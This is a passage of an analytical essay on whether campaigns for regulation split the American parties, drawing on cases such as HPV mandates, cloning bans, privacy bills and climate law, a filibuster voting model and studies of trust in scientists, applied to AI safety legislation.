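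That experiment combined political and medical disagreement, so it can't show which mattered. Fowler and Gollust (2015) tested them separately in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*. As they explain in The Society Pages (2015), people who first learned of the political conflict from the experiment became less supportive of vaccination in general, while those who read only about medical arguments did not. They also found that news stories kept mentioning the political fight after states had turned to milder measures, such as educating the public or paying for the vaccine.

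These results support advocates who want to keep health rules out of political news, but they are weaker evidence about party polarisation. A mandate can lose support among both Democrats and Republicans, which would make it harder to pass but would not divide the parties. The reported results of the 2010 experiment do not show whether the two groups reacted differently.

### Which features go with a split?

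The table compares the campaigns on five features that could explain why only some divided the parties. The entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| | Car safety | Ozone | Nuclear power | GM crops | HPV mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did politicians of one party lead? | Mostly Democrats, with Republican support | No | Democrats in some states | No in the US; Greens were prominent in Europe | No; the best-known supporter was a Republican |
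| Did the remedy touch an existing party quarrel? | Only over regulating business in general | Only over regulating business in general | Yes, over energy and the environment | Only over regulating business in general | Yes, over sex education and parents' rights |
| Was industry united against the rule? | Yes, at first | At first, but not by 1986 | Mostly | Mostly in the US; European supermarkets gave way | No; the manufacturer wanted the rule |
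| How visible was the harm? | Very | Fairly, after 1985 | Little before 1979, then very | Hardly at all | Little, as cancer develops years after infection |
| How polarised were the parties already? | Little | Moderately | Little | Strongly in the US by the 2010s | Strongly |
| Did the American parties split? | No | No | Partly | Hardly at all | Somewhat |

Leadership by one party does not explain the pattern. Democrats led on car safety and Republicans voted with them, while a Republican governor could not persuade his own party to support HPV mandates. Industry opposition does not explain it either, since carmakers fought compulsory standards and the only manufacturer in the HPV case asked for the mandate. General polarisation also explains it poorly, because American voters agreed about GM food while disagreeing about most other political issues.

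Whether the parties divided best matches whether the remedy touched an existing dispute between them. Nuclear power and HPV mandates both did, and both produced at least some division. Human cloning, which drew in the older dispute about abortion, also fits, as does racial bias in state AI laws. But the match depends on what counts as an existing dispute. Car safety standards and the ozone treaty both increased government control over business, which Republicans have opposed since long before the 1960s. If that counts, every case touched an existing dispute, and this factor no longer separates the cases that divided the parties from those that didn't.

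Visible harm seems to matter more for whether a rule passes than for whether the parties split. Road deaths and Three Mile Island gave legislators and regulators a reason to act quickly. GM crops are the exception, because European governments regulated them strictly without evidence that anyone had fallen ill from eating them. Advocates who warn about AI catastrophes are in a similar position, because the worst harms they describe have not happened.

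### What five cases can't settle

Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Several features also changed together. By the time the Senate voted on the ozone treaty, the harm was visible, industry had softened its position and a Republican president supported the treaty, so nobody can say which mattered most.

The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write about campaigns that won a landmark law or caused a memorable fight, and pay less attention to those that one party blocked early. Nobody has worked out what share of all the confrontational campaigns of the past sixty years divided the parties, so we can't use these cases to estimate the odds that a confrontational AI campaign would. But car safety alone shows that confrontational campaigns don't always divide them.

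The three oldest cases come from a different party system. In 1966 the Democrats included southern conservatives, and the Republicans included northern liberals such as Jacob Javits of New York, who sat on Ribicoff's subcommittee. A Republican who voted for a Democratic bill often agreed with many Democrats on other subjects. In recent Congresses, the most conservative Democrat has usually voted to the left of the most liberal Republican, and either party could realistically have won control at each election. Members now have more reason to deny the other party a success, as Lee's work on presidents suggests.

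Senate votes on the ozone treaty have become more partisan. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in 1988. In September 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment 69 to 27, and all 27 opponents were Republicans. The amendment extends the treaty to chemicals that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. These chemicals spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Either the parties' greater hostility or the link to climate change could account for the lost votes. Still, 21 Republicans supported the amendment, enough to give it the two-thirds majority that treaties need.

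American manufacturers wanted those votes because they had already developed replacements and expected to sell them abroad. The other recent laws among these cases also had the support of the industries they covered. The 2016 labelling law replaced a stricter state rule, and the 2024 nuclear law made licences easier to obtain. None of them resembles the 1966 law, in which both parties imposed strict rules on a powerful industry that was still resisting them.

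## Does a party split stop laws from passing, and do those that pass last?

Nobody in Congress voted against the 1966 car safety bill on final passage, so its supporters did not have to weaken it to win the last few votes. Supporters usually have to make such concessions when a bill divides the parties. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Krehbiel argues that they must concede enough to win the decisive vote, which is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto rather than the one that gives the bill a simple majority.

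### The sixtieth senator

Suppose the strictness of an AI law runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 100. Each senator has an ideal level and votes for a bill if it is closer to that level than existing law, which is at 0 because there is no law at present. If we rank the 100 senators from the one who wants the strictest rule to the one who wants the weakest, and the 60th prefers a bill to no rule, then so do the 59 before them, who want something at least as strict. The bill then has the 60 votes it needs to survive a filibuster.

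Suppose 0 on the scale means no rule, and the 60th senator, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster, has an ideal of 45. Both 0 and 90 are 45 points from her ideal, so she prefers anything between them to no rule. A senator in the middle of the chamber, with an ideal of 55, can therefore write a bill at 55 and pass it without changing it to overcome a filibuster.

Then the parties split, and 53 senators want 70 while 47 want 10. The 60th senator is now one of the 47. A rule at 20 is as far from her ideal as no rule, so nothing stricter than 20 can get 60 votes. The majority still prefers 20 to nothing, so Congress passes a weak law. If the 47 want 0 instead, every bill moves policy away from their ideal and nothing passes. In this model, a party split weakens the law, and blocks it only when at least 41 senators prefer no rule to any rule on offer.

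If the president opposes a bill, the number of Senate votes needed rises to 67. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with family leave, the right to take unpaid time off work for a new baby or a sick relative. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Congress could not override him. Bill Clinton signed a similar bill about two weeks after taking office in 1993.

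The filibuster also protects laws that already exist. Suppose Congress has managed to pass a rule at 60, and an election then gives 53 seats to the party that wants 10. That party needs 60 votes to weaken the rule, but the other 47 senators want 70 and prefer a rule at 60 to anything lower, so the rule stays.

The model assumes that senators care only about what the law does. Frances Lee's research on presidents suggests that senators also care about who gets the credit, which can prevent any law from passing where the model predicts a weak one. A senator whose ideal is 10 can gain at most 10 points from any bill. If she loses more than that by giving the other party a success, she will block even the rule she would have written herself. Supporters can sometimes offset that loss by offering her something else she wants, such as preemption of state laws.

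### What Congress passes when the parties disagree

If the deciding senator usually belongs to the minority party, most laws should pass with votes from both parties. James Curry and Frances Lee found this pattern in votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. In every two-year Congress, on average, more than 71 per cent of the House minority party voted for these bills. For the most important laws the average was 66 per cent, and it did not clearly decline as the parties moved apart.

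Those figures leave out bills that failed because the parties split, so Curry and Lee also tracked 254 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2016. The majority got most of what it wanted on 20 per cent of them, some on 31 per cent and nothing on 49 per cent. Failure became more common over time and was worst in the 2010s. According to a University of Maryland summary, majority parties won clear victories without support from the minority party and its top leaders on only 10 of the 254 priorities, or 4 per cent.

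Nine of those ten victories came while one party held the presidency and both chambers. They include the family leave law, Barack Obama's health insurance law and the financial regulations that followed the 2008 banking crisis. Major laws can therefore pass with one party's votes, but they rarely do, and those that pass this way can be among the most important.

Since 2016, it may have become less rare for one party to force legislation through. The Pell Center, a research centre at Salve Regina University, calculates that Democrats forced through more than half of the legislation the Senate passed in 2021 and 2022, the highest share since 1945. That figure includes bills that stopped in the House as well as those that became law.

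In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), the political scientist Sarah Binder measured deadlock in each Congress from 1947 to 2012. She used *New York Times* editorials to list the issues awaiting legislation, then counted how many Congress left unresolved. Among issues that the newspaper raised at least four times, the share left unresolved rose over the decades and reached 71 per cent in 2011–12. Deadlock was more frequent when the parties were more polarised and when the House and Senate disagreed. Binder's explanation, which fits Krehbiel's model, is that as the parties move apart, the middle senator and the 60th senator want increasingly different things.

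Some of her results count against the advice to keep an issue quiet. Congress failed to act on about 54 per cent of the issues that the newspaper mentioned once, compared with about 43 per cent of those it mentioned most. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no sign that attention itself causes deadlock. Congress acted on all eight prominent issues that arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, while leaving just under half of the others unresolved.

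Binder's list reflects the priorities of a liberal newspaper, so a conservative might see some of the failures as successes. She also scores Congress generously. When the parties could not agree on how to pay for roads, they passed a two-year highway law instead of the usual six-year one, and she counted it as a success. She describes many recent agreements as half-measures, which is the weakening that Krehbiel's model predicts.

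Simple counts of bills are less useful because they can miss bills that become law as part of larger ones. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) describes the Congress of 2023 and 2024. University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports that more than 200 bills passed alone in that Congress and about 200 more became law inside larger packages. Congress has often passed AI provisions this way, in its annual defence bill.

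Polarisation may also change the timing of laws. Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier* describes a study that linked polarisation to longer periods of inaction, interrupted by larger changes. That resembles Baumgartner and Jones's account of issues in the open arena. The evidence is a correlation, but it suggests that advocates facing years of deadlock should have a detailed bill ready for when it ends.

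### Cloning: agreement on the danger and no law

Krehbiel's model implies that two sides who agree on part of a rule should at least be able to pass that part. American politicians agreed on part of a rule on human cloning but failed to pass it.

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The following month President Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone people, but his order did not apply to private laboratories. Hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning, which uses a cloned embryo to start a pregnancy. Members disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and destroy it to extract stem cells, hoping to develop treatments for disease.

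The Center for Public Integrity's *In Congress, a cloning stalemate* (2004) describes two coalitions of nearly equal strength. Anti-abortion groups, religious conservatives and churches regarded any research on human embryos as immoral and wanted to ban cloning for both reproduction and research. Scientists, doctors, biotechnology companies and patients' groups wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Members of Congress had introduced 44 cloning bills by then.

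In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban human cloning. The penalties would have applied even to scientists who created cloned cells purely for research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Strict Ban on Human Cloning* (2001). President George W. Bush supported the bill. The Senate was roughly evenly divided between this bill and a narrower alternative, with about 12 senators undecided, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*.

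The dispute had not yet split along party lines. Sam Brownback, a Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, led the Senate campaign for the broad ban. Republicans Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch and Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy supported the narrower bill. According to *Legislative Updates*, published by the government's medical research agency, NIH, talks collapsed in June 2002 when Brownback refused an offer to debate cloning bills without amendments. The next month, Bush's council on bioethics unanimously recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. It split on research cloning, with ten members wanting a four-year moratorium and seven wanting to allow the work under regulation.

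In December 2002 a company linked to a religious movement claimed to have produced the first cloned baby. It never offered proof, but the House soon voted again. *Cloning*, a record of that Congress's bills, shows that members rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 237 to 164, then passed the broad ban by 241 to 155. Agres reported in *House passes anti-cloning measure* that the broad ban had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. The Senate never took up the bill.

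In 2007 Democrats, who by then controlled the House, proposed a ban on reproductive cloning only. The bill needed a two-thirds majority under a fast-track procedure, but lost by 204 votes to 213. The vote now split largely by party. Fox News' *House rejects Democratic bill to ban human cloning* reported that 190 of the 221 Democrats who voted were in favour, but only 14 of the 196 Republicans. The White House had threatened that morning to veto any bill that allowed research cloning, according to Fry-Revere (2007). Congress has never passed a federal ban on human cloning.

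Dave Weldon, the Republican who sponsored the broad bans, explained his vote in SpaceDaily's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill*. Asked whether half a loaf was better than none, he said that in this case "half a loaf is worse". Krehbiel's model doesn't account for this answer, because it implies that someone who wants a full ban should accept a narrow one if it lies halfway between a full ban and no law. But Weldon's side believed that a law against implanting cloned embryos would amount to approval of creating and destroying them, so they saw the narrow ban as a different policy and preferred no law.

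The bills failed because any ban had to specify what scientists could do with embryos, and that reopened the argument about abortion. Britain, which had settled its rules on embryo research in 1990, banned reproductive cloning separately in 2001. An American AI bill could fail in a similar way if passing a measure that both parties support, such as testing for catastrophic risks, required them to settle a long-standing disagreement.

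### Privacy: a 53–2 vote and no law

Bills can also fail when the parties mostly agree. Federal laws protect particular kinds of personal data, such as medical and bank records, but none sets general rules for what companies may collect and sell. In 2023 Pew Research Center found that 72 per cent of Americans, and 68 per cent of Republicans, wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data.

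Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited companies to the data they needed to provide a product or service, or for other listed purposes, and given people a restricted right to sue. According to *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026), Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, then declined to hold a vote. Pelosi represented California, whose leaders objected that the bill would override parts of the state's privacy law. Krehbiel's model leaves out a Speaker's power to stop a bill that would probably have passed.

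The next bill, in 2024, again had a Republican and a Democratic author, but older party disputes entered the negotiations. Some Republicans objected to a provision against using personal data to discriminate. When the bill's Republican author removed it, Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, opposed allowing private lawsuits, and word spread that the Republican leadership would not take the bill up.

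House Republicans wrote the 2026 version, the SECURE Data Act, by themselves. It would override state laws on everything it covers, leave enforcement to government and let companies collect any data relevant to the purposes they disclose. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes a clear party division in June, with Republicans asking for one national standard and Democrats defending stronger state laws. By late September, a privacy specialist quoted in Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) was calling the chance of a law that year "vanishingly small".

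A narrower bill has got further. In June the House passed a children's online safety package negotiated by the senior Republican and Democrat on the relevant committee. It would protect older teenagers' data, create a national register of data brokers and preempt fewer state laws. The Senate had not taken it up by the start of September, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

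The privacy bills became more partisan only after the 2022 agreement failed, so the party split can't have caused that failure. Delay also made a federal law harder to pass. Five states had general privacy laws in July 2022, and 22 had them by June 2026. As Kerry notes, each new law gives more members of Congress a home-state law to protect from preemption. The same could happen with AI as more states regulate it.

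### Climate: passed by one vote and cut by one vote

The Senate opposed a strict climate treaty before voters in the two parties had moved far apart. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Clinton's government signed the Kyoto treaty in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. Clinton's publicity campaign for the treaty began three months after that vote, so it can't explain the senators' opposition.

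Later bills to cap emissions failed, with some members crossing party lines. In 2003 a bill by the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman lost by 55 votes to 43, with six Republicans in favour and ten Democrats against. In June 2009 the House passed a cap by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. Democrats and their allies held 60 Senate seats for several months around that time, but some of their senators from states that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry would not back the bill. Lindsey Graham, the main Republican negotiator, withdrew in April 2010, and Democratic leaders gave up that July without holding a Senate vote.

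The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in a 2013 report that the climate bill failed in 2010 partly because its supporters relied too heavily on private bargaining and put too little public pressure on senators. Large environmental groups had agreed a plan with major companies and expected moderate Republicans to follow. They had not organised voters who would punish a senator for opposing the bill, while conservative activists were threatening Republicans who supported it. The recession and the long fight over health insurance also hurt the bill.

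In August 2022 Democrats finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes. They used a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by simple majority. The Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie.

This procedure moved the deciding vote from the 60th senator to the 50th, Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia. Democrats had planned to pay electricity companies that switched quickly to clean power and charge those that did not, but dropped the plan because Manchin opposed it. The final law consisted mainly of tax credits and grants, officially estimated at about $370 billion over ten years. A charge on methane leaks was one of its few penalties. A party that governs alone therefore still has to satisfy its most reluctant member, and the rules on what a bill passed by simple majority can include favour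 subsidies over regulation.

In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut back the climate law, and Vice President JD Vance broke another 50–50 tie. The resulting budget law ended the tax credits for buying electric cars in September and those for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms had to begin construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for tax credits. The law also cancelled unspent grants and postponed the methane charge to 2034.

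When 51 votes are enough, the model predicts that 53 senators who want a law set at 70 can pass it. If an election replaces them with 53 who want 10, the new majority can lower it to 10.

The repeal was partial, and credits for nuclear, geothermal and battery projects continue into the 2030s. In 2024, 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to abolish all the credits, because companies were already building factories that relied on them. Most of the 18 voted for the 2025 law anyway, so the local benefits gave the climate law only limited protection.

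### Which laws last

Research on repeal suggests that the climate law met its fate unusually quickly, but for a common reason. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the federal domestic spending programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end or lose money as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it was when they were created. *Congress in Reverse* (2020), by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, examined major repeals since the 1870s and found them most likely when a united party returned to power after a long time in the minority.

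Support from both parties does not guarantee that a law will last. In 1988 large majorities in both chambers of Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to cover very long illnesses. Better-off pensioners, who had to pay extra for it, protested so strongly that Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

A law that one party passes alone can also survive. No Republican voted for the final version of Obama's health insurance law in 2010. By 2017, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, millions of people had insurance through the law. The Republican attempt to repeal large parts of it failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49, with three Republicans voting against repeal. Later that year Republicans abolished the penalty for being uninsured, which they could do by simple majority because it was a tax. Insurers still had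 to accept people who were already ill.

Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a law lasts if it creates groups with a reason to defend it. Airline deregulation in 1978 survived because new airlines built their businesses on it. The 1986 tax reform, which both parties supported, removed many special exemptions but gave no organised group a strong interest in keeping them out, and Congress gradually put many back. By this reasoning, an AI testing law would be more likely to last if it produced a profession of independent testers, or if companies that had already paid to comply wanted to stop cheaper rivals from avoiding the cost.

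Comparing how long bipartisan and one-party laws survive would not show which route is better. Laws with broad support often require less of anyone, so fewer people oppose them and they last longer. How much durability matters also depends on what a law leaves behind. Factories that companies built with climate subsidies will still be there after the subsidies end, whereas repealing a duty to test AI models would remove most of the protection it provides.

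Congress could not use the tax and spending route for most AI safety rules, such as a licensing requirement, because their effect on the budget would be incidental. Such rules would normally have to overcome a filibuster, but the filibuster would then help protect them from repeal. Joe Biden's executive order on AI had no such protection, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

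Even when a statute lasts, its effect depends on the president who applies it. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 almost unanimously, and it is still in force. In 2009 Obama's administration found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate them under the act without new legislation. Trump's administration has since moved to withdraw the finding.

### Where one party governs alone

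In 39 states, one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers at the start of 2026. Most state legislatures have nothing like the US Senate's 60-vote rule, so the governing party can usually pass strict laws without the other party's votes.

Some of these laws have survived attempts to repeal them. In 2021, Democrats in Washington state passed a cap on greenhouse gas emissions, with a market in permits that raised the cost of fuel. Opponents gathered enough signatures to put repeal on the 2024 ballot, but about 62 per cent of voters chose to keep the law. Washington leans Democratic, but the result shows that a binding rule with visible costs can survive a well-funded campaign against it.

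A party that controls a state's government cannot always pass laws. In Oregon, two-thirds of senators must be present for a vote. Democrats had a comfortable majority in 2019 and 2020, but Republican senators blocked two bills to cap emissions by staying away from the capitol. The Democratic governor, Kate Brown, then ordered state agencies to limit emissions themselves. In Virginia, Democrats passed a law in 2020 to join a regional carbon market. A Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, withdrew the state at the end of 2023, and a judge ruled the following year that he had no authority to do so.

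State rules can also affect companies across the country, since manufacturers often prefer to make one product for every state. For decades California has set stricter limits on car pollution than the federal government, with federal permission, and about a dozen other states follow them. But this national reach makes such rules a target for the other party in Washington. In 2025 congressional Republicans cancelled the permissions behind California's newest limits, including its plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. They used a procedure for overturning federal regulations that needs only a simple majority, although Congress's auditors had concluded that it did not apply to these permissions.

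## Does party conflict discredit the experts who raised the concern?

Legislators rely on experts to warn them of technical dangers, and officials who apply the resulting rules need experts to tell them what counts as safe. If one party's voters stop trusting those experts, its politicians can ignore them with little risk of losing votes.

Experts might lose trust because they advocate a policy, because they endorse a candidate or party, or because opponents call them partisan whatever they do. Researchers who warn about AI can control only the first two.

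### Scientists who ask for a policy

In summer 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and asked Americans how credible he was. The science news site IFLScience reports that 1,235 people took part. Some read that Wilson was a climate scientist, others that he was chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each participant saw one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview. In the mildest, he reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action on climate change without saying what kind, or argued for a particular policy.

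Neither Wilson's credibility nor that of scientists in general noticeably fell when he called for action, or even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants, one of the researchers wrote in The Conversation. Barack Obama's administration proposed limits on power plant emissions that summer, so Wilson was taking a position in a current party dispute. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to the earth science magazine Eos. The researchers suspected that people were reacting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself.

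The experiment tested six Facebook posts, a mild form of advocacy, and participants rated all of them as more scientific than political. It did not cover rallies, opinion columns or criticism of a party. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say or do anything.

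Experts can also help a policy win support from both sides. For *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022), Flores, Cole and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020. Each participant read one of two pandemic plans. One aimed mainly to keep case numbers down and included an 18-month lockdown, while the other gave more weight to economic recovery and included a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization.

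Liberals and conservatives both liked a plan more when their own side proposed it. Plans from experts or from a coalition divided them less and had broader support. The difference was largest in Sweden, which has many parties, and the United States was not unusual, so the pattern does not depend on a two-party system. A follow-up with 2,463 of the American participants found the same pattern for plans to share vaccines with other countries.

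In these experiments, the experts acted without politicians. Flores and colleagues did not test a plan backed by experts and only one party, which is the situation many AI safety advocates fear.

### A journal that endorses a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023) tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. In summer 2021 half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

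Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their rating of how well informed it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 20th percentile, and their rating of its impartiality fell by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, the first rating rose by 0.11 and the second by 0.05, though the 0.05 rise could be due to chance.

Reading about the endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to choose *Nature* as a source. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37 per cent asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement improved anyone's opinion of Biden.

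Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. The endorsement therefore reduced trust in *Nature* most, but it also reduced trust in scientists who had endorsed nobody. A less famous endorser might not have this wider effect. Zhang measured reactions only once, so they may have faded. He also did not test whether the same criticism of Trump would have reduced trust less without an endorsement.

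Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* had endorsed Biden lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who had been sure it had. They seem to have been reacting to what they learned about the journal, not just to Biden's name. If so, experts with a reputation for neutrality would lose the most trust by endorsing a candidate.

### What the March for Science adds

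In April 2017, three months after Trump first took office, scientists and their supporters held March for Science rallies across the United States. The organisers wanted to present science as nonpartisan, but one of Kotcher's co-authors warned in The Conversation that conservatives might see the march as a protest against Trump. Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same people three days before and two days after the march. Liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative, while attitudes to scientific research hardly changed. Other news could have contributed, though the surveys were only five days apart.

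Zhang reconciles the studies using a scale that Donner proposed. At one end, scientists only describe facts. Further along, they recommend policies, and near the other end they urge political tactics, such as voting for someone or joining a protest. The risk to their credibility grows as they move along the scale. Dr Wilson only recommended policies, while *Nature* told people how to vote.

The results also fit the explanation that experts lose trust when they reveal which political side they are on. If a scientist urged people to boycott a company that neither party defends, Donner's scale would predict a high risk because a boycott is a political tactic, whereas this explanation would predict a low one. None of these studies tests such a case. Both explanations suggest that an AI researcher would lose few listeners by testifying for a licensing bill but many by endorsing a candidate.

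### Experts who lose trust without endorsing anyone

Conservatives in Kotcher's experiment found Dr Wilson less credible than liberals did even when he only reported a measurement, so he could not have avoided this by keeping quiet about policy. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* similarly reports that discussing the risks of a controversial subject can affect how people see a scientist's politics and credibility.

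The best-known American example is Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease specialist who advised presidents of both parties from the 1980s onwards. Polls by KFF, a health research organisation, show that the share of Republicans who trusted him for information on the virus fell from 77 per cent in April 2020 to 48 per cent in September, while Democrats' trust rose slightly. In October, after Trump's campaign used his words in an advertisement, Fauci objected that he had never publicly endorsed a candidate. Trump called him a disaster the same month. Republicans' trust therefore fell without Fauci having endorsed anyone, though politicians' attacks may not account for the whole fall, because he had also supported unpopular restrictions.

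Republicans' trust in scientists as a group fell as well. The share who had confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests dropped from 82 per cent in January 2019 to 56 per cent in May 2023, according to the Survey Center on American Life (2023). In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026), as reported by IFLScience, 65 per cent of Republicans and 90 per cent of Democrats expressed confidence in scientists. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did.

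Endorsements probably explain only a small part of this gap. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters who had not read about *Nature*'s endorsement rated scientists' knowledge 0.76 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did, and their impartiality 0.94 lower. Reading about the endorsement widened each gap by only about 0.18. Some participants may have heard about it before the experiment, but lockdowns, school closures and years of hostile comments from politicians are more likely to have caused most of the gap.

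### How critics describe AI risk researchers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the angriest replies came from other researchers who wanted AI companies to behave more responsibly. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), these researchers thought the letter neglected harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also accused people who worry about human extinction of being a narrow elite, handling conflicts of interest badly and drawing money and attention away from more pressing problems.

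Investors and company scientists made some of the same accusations for different reasons. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the movement against AI risk to a cult and wrote that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers." The word "doomer" caught on with opponents of regulation, including Trump's former adviser David Sacks.

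Andreessen also complained that some executives wanted regulation because it would shield them from new rivals, a charge that later became common among Trump's allies. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He told the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that their warnings were helping people who wanted to ban openly shared AI models. Vice President JD Vance repeated the argument about rivals in Paris in February 2025, saying that governments should be suspicious of safety rules that a dominant company requests.

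Sacks linked this accusation to party politics. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into writing rules that served its interests. He also accused the company of using Democratic states to bring in "woke AI". This went further than the complaints of 2023, most of which had nothing to do with either party.

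The accusation that one donor network is behind the warnings has some basis. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was financing a programme that paid for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation has also been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In August 2025 the leaders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, described their opponents as "a vast force" trying to slow AI down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Their group had more than $100 million from technology investors and executives and planned to support candidates from both parties.

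### How the researchers reply

Hinton responded to the suggestion of a commercial motive in October 2023 by pointing out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Supporters of regulation also point out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill, backed by Hinton and Bengio, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. Their opposition is hard to explain if the bill favoured the largest companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that a later California law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

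These replies defend some advocates better than others. Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is disinterested. A company that already employs a large safety staff may gain from rules that its rivals would find expensive, even if the smallest firms are exempt.

Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers object that critics lump together several distinct philosophies and blame everyone who worries about AI for all of them. These researchers argue that preparing for catastrophes is reasonable whatever else its proponents believe. That is a fair defence of the arguments. But funding still affects which experts have the time and contacts to reach Congress, so lawmakers have good reason to ask who pays an adviser, including one who opposes regulation.

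### Trust in AI scientists

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked Americans 13 questions about scientists in different fields, including whether those scientists are competent, unbiased and careful about unintended consequences. The table gives the average trustworthiness score, from 1 to 5, and the gap between liberals and conservatives across all 13 questions.

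| Field and year of survey | Trustworthiness | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Climate science, 2023 | 3.62 | 1.32 |
| Science in general, 2025 | 3.56 | 0.85 |
| AI science, 2024 | 2.99 | 0.48 |
| AI science, 2025 | 2.97 | 0.28 |

Despite decades of party conflict over climate change, Americans on average rated climate scientists about as highly as scientists in general, although the conflict is associated with a wide political split in trust. AI scientists, by contrast, received low ratings from people of all political views. The political gap in their ratings did not widen between February 2024 and February 2025, although this period included a well-publicised fight over the California bill and Trump's return to office.

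These figures therefore show no partisan loss of trust that advocacy could have caused. Walter and colleagues did not ask about AI scientists before the pause letter of 2023, so we can't tell whether the average was already low by then. They also asked about "AI scientists" without separating those who warn about AI from those who build it. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, and someone who believed Hinton's warnings might well give them a low score on that question.

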